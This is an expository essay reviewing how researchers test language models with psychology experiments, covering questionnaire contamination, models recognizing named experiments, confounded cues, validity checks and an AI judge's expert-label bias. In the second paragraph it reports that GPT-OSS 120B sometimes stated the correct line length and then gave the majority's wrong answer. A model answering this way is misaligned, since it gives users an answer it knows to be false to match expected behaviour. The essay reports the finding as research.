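Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models' memory of four popular questionnaires on personality, values and morality. When the researchers removed the key word from each statement, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39% for all the models. When told to aim for a particular score on a statement, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, compared with about two points for random answers. The models were also nearly perfect at matching statements to the traits they measure, but this is weaker evidence of memory, because anyone who understands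 the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion.

A model may recognize an experiment and what it is supposed to show even when researchers write new items. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compares prompts that name the experiment with prompts that present the same task as routine work. In a text version of Asch's line task, GPT-OSS 120B never followed the wrong majority in 120 routine trials. When the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the majority 83% of the time, more than twice the rate of Asch's subjects. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's wrong answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt.

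New items didn't solve this problem for framing. On the disease problem, GPT-OSS 120B had a framing effect of 0.02 with the routine prompt and 0.62 when the prompt named the experiment. When an invented scenario replaced the disease, the effect with the experiment named was larger, at 0.79. The model can't have been repeating memorized percentages for an invented scenario, so it may have been applying what it had learned about framing experiments in general. However, the test used only one scenario of each kind.

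Knowledge of an experiment doesn't always produce the human result. Naming the experiment hardly changed GPT-OSS 120B's anchoring. The model also showed almost no sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it, although its training text must contain many descriptions of that effect. (The prompts did state that stopping made more financial sense.)

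*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a way to check whether training text could account for a result. The researcher shows the experiment to models from other developers and asks them to predict how a person would respond. If these models predict the direction and size of the effect, the experiment can't distinguish a model with a human-like process from one that continues a text as expected.

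Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict the results of a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. All three said they didn't know the study, and all three correctly predicted the size of both changes. This doesn't rule out an anxiety-like state in GPT-4, because a model with such a state would give the same answers to the questionnaire.

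The same check would work for an AI judge. Other models could predict how much an expert's name would sway a human grader. If their predictions also matched the shift in the judge's grades, that human-like shift would be poor evidence of a human-like process, but it would still distort the grades.

### Cues that change more than one thing

A prompt with the cue may differ from the control prompt in more ways than the experimenter intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment by George Gui and Olivier Toubia in which a model decided whether to buy a product at different prices. When the price went from $5 to $8, the model apparently treated competitors' prices and past prices as higher too, so the chance of buying at first went up with the price.

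Both obvious fixes have drawbacks. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt made them unnaturally prominent. Telling the model about the experimental design restored a plausible demand curve, but it may also change the behavior under study, as naming Asch's experiment did.

The words "written by a professor" might suggest to an AI judge that the question comes from a university course, or that the developer wants the author to matter. Human subjects also pick up hints about what an experimenter expects, so psychologists add control conditions. These work for models too.

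### Norms for people and norms for judges

A version of Gigerenzer's objection to the experimenter's norm also applies to models. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest asking what habits would suit the text a model learned from. If a model was trained on many exchanges in which experts were right, it may be reasonable for it to give expert labels some weight.

A developer can partly avoid this dispute by making the norm a rule. A university that grades exams anonymously has decided that a student's past record shouldn't affect the grade, even if it believes the record is informative. Likewise, if a developer decides that authors' names must not affect verdicts, any shift caused by a name breaks the rule, even if the shift was reasonable. But breaking a rule isn't necessarily a reasoning error, so a psychological theory about why people reason badly may not apply.

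### The same answer from different causes

Two systems can give the same answers but reach them in different ways. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this point about Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training rewarded agreement with people, so agreement alone doesn't show that it works the way people do.

Sun and colleagues tested the step from behavior to process with choices between a standard product and a premium one. Some prompts described an indulgent purchase, such as a treat after earning a small reward, and others a practical one. According to the theory they tested, context leads people to think of jam, for example, as either a luxury or a staple, and this changes how much they care about quality and price. The premium jam's advantage is

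*w*(quality) × difference in quality − *w*(price) × difference in price

In an indulgent context, *w*(quality) should rise relative to *w*(price).

All 12 models chose the premium product more often in the indulgent context, on average more than twice as often as in the practical one. Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and descriptions slightly to estimate how sensitive ten of the models were to price and quality. Pairing each of these models with five kinds of context gave 50 combinations. The model became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of them. If each sensitivity had gone up or down at random, the figure would have been about 25%.

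An invented example shows how different processes can lead to the same choice. Suppose the premium jam's quality is worth 4 points to a buyer and its higher price subtracts 5, so the buyer takes the standard jam. The indulgent context could change these values to 5 and 2, which gives the premium jam an advantage of 3 points (5 − 2 = 3). Or it could leave them unchanged and add 4 points to anything labeled premium, which gives the same advantage (4 − 5 + 4 = 3). If the price difference then doubles, a buyer whose values changed still prefers the premium jam (5 − 4 = 1), but a buyer who adds points for the label prefers the standard one (4 − 10 + 4 = −2).

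Sun and colleagues didn't give people the same questions, so their result depends on the theory being right about people. Still, it shows why a matching shift in choices is weak evidence about process. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model works by P, and that a human-like shift is 90% likely if it does and 80% likely if it doesn't. Observing the shift multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, which raises the 20% to only 22%. A result that is 90% likely under P and 20% likely otherwise would raise it to 53%.

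Schulz and Scheuber give an example from animal research. Animals that receive shocks they can't escape often fail to escape later shocks, even when they could. They may have learned that their actions are useless, or passivity may be the default, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. For decades, both explanations fit the experiments. Researchers then took rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel and silenced a brain region thought to be needed for this suppression. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second explanation predicted.

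Experiments of this kind are rare for language models. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Three of them tested a psychiatric theory against rival theories, and none was conclusive.

Skeptical conclusions are uncertain too. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the Moses illusion, in which people fail to notice a false assumption in a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know it was Noah's ark. A language model that makes a similar mistake may also have the relevant knowledge, so the mistake doesn't prove that it lacks understanding.

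### Two validity frameworks and one claim

Lin, a psychologist, first posted two frameworks for such research in 2025. One is a review that draws on psychological testing to examine what a score means, and on research into cause and effect to examine whether the manipulation caused the change and how far the result generalizes. The other, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), turns this into six stages: define the claim, validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyze the data, and report only what the evidence supports. Bigger claims need more evidence, but only a claim that a model works like a human mind requires interventions on the model's internals.

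Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers and picks the worse one 20% of the time. When the worse answer is labeled as written by a leading expert, the judge picks it 32% of the time, a bias score of 0.12. A researcher concludes that the judge "has authority bias". The table applies the checks in Lin's review to this claim.

| Check | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the shift recur? | Repeat the runs and try "senior specialist" |
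| Content | Does one label cover authority in general? | Add textbooks, institutions and job titles |
| Response process | Does the judge react to expertise or to any label? | Use a label that gives the author's hometown |
| Internal structure | Do the authority cues belong together? | See whether pairs that shift with one cue also shift with others |
| Relations to other measures | Is the score specific to authority? | Compare it with another authority test and with a test of length preference |
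| Consequences | What happens if someone acts on the score? | Check whether hiding authors removes useful evidence |
| Internal validity | Did the label cause the shift? | Keep the model version, settings and answer order fixed |
| External validity | Does the result hold elsewhere? | Test other judges, subjects and prompt formats |
| Construct validity of the cue | Does the label work through authority? | Vary the author's title and stated accuracy separately |
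| Statistical conclusions | Is the estimate precise enough? | Treat pairs, not runs, as the sample, and fix the analysis in advance |

Just one of these checks could undermine the claim. Suppose the hometown label raises the figure to 27%, so that expertise accounts for only 5 of the 12 points. If the judge picked the worse answer only with the expert label in 20 pairs, and only with the hometown label in 10 pairs, the 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment would show that labels sway the judge, but not that expertise matters.

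Lin also has a rule for naming what a test measures. By default, the name should plainly describe the behavior, as "expert-label shift" does. A term like "authority-like" requires an argument that the behavior resembles the human bias in theory as well as in name. The human term itself requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in people and models. In Lin's example, "LLM selfhood" becomes "self-referential response consistency". The longer name is clumsy, and "authority bias" does no harm when a researcher defines it purely as behavior, but readers who know about Milgram may still assume that the judge feels some pressure to obey.

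### Claims that don't depend on the comparison

The researcher could instead report that, on these 200 pairs, the expert label raised the rate at which the judge chose the worse answer from 20% to 32%. This claim needs careful measurement but no comparison with people. It is true whether the judge copied a pattern from its training text, treated the label as evidence or did something else. It is also enough for a developer to decide whether to hide authors' names, as long as the pairs and the prompt resemble the judge's real work, which a prompt that names a famous experiment does not.

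Predicting that this judge will also follow majorities relies on the comparison with people, or on a theory that links the two biases. Nobody has yet shown that scores on human bias tests predict how models judge, so it is safer to test the judge with a majority cue.

Psychology can also suggest remedies to try, but a remedy's success doesn't confirm that the bias has a human-like cause. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which a mindfulness text lowered models' ratings of emotions that the researchers had induced. But the text also cut the ratings by more than half when the researchers had induced nothing, so the drop wasn't evidence that it had relieved an emotion. A trial on a judge also needs a test without the cue, because an instruction that makes the judge more generous whether or not the cue is present can look like a remedy. Some remedies, such as starting a new conversation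 without the expert's name, also work on models for reasons that don't apply to people.

Researchers can test directly how a judge behaves on other tasks and whether a remedy works, instead of inferring either from the analogy with people. But a claim that the judge works by the same process as people still requires a comparison with them, because it is a claim about similarity.
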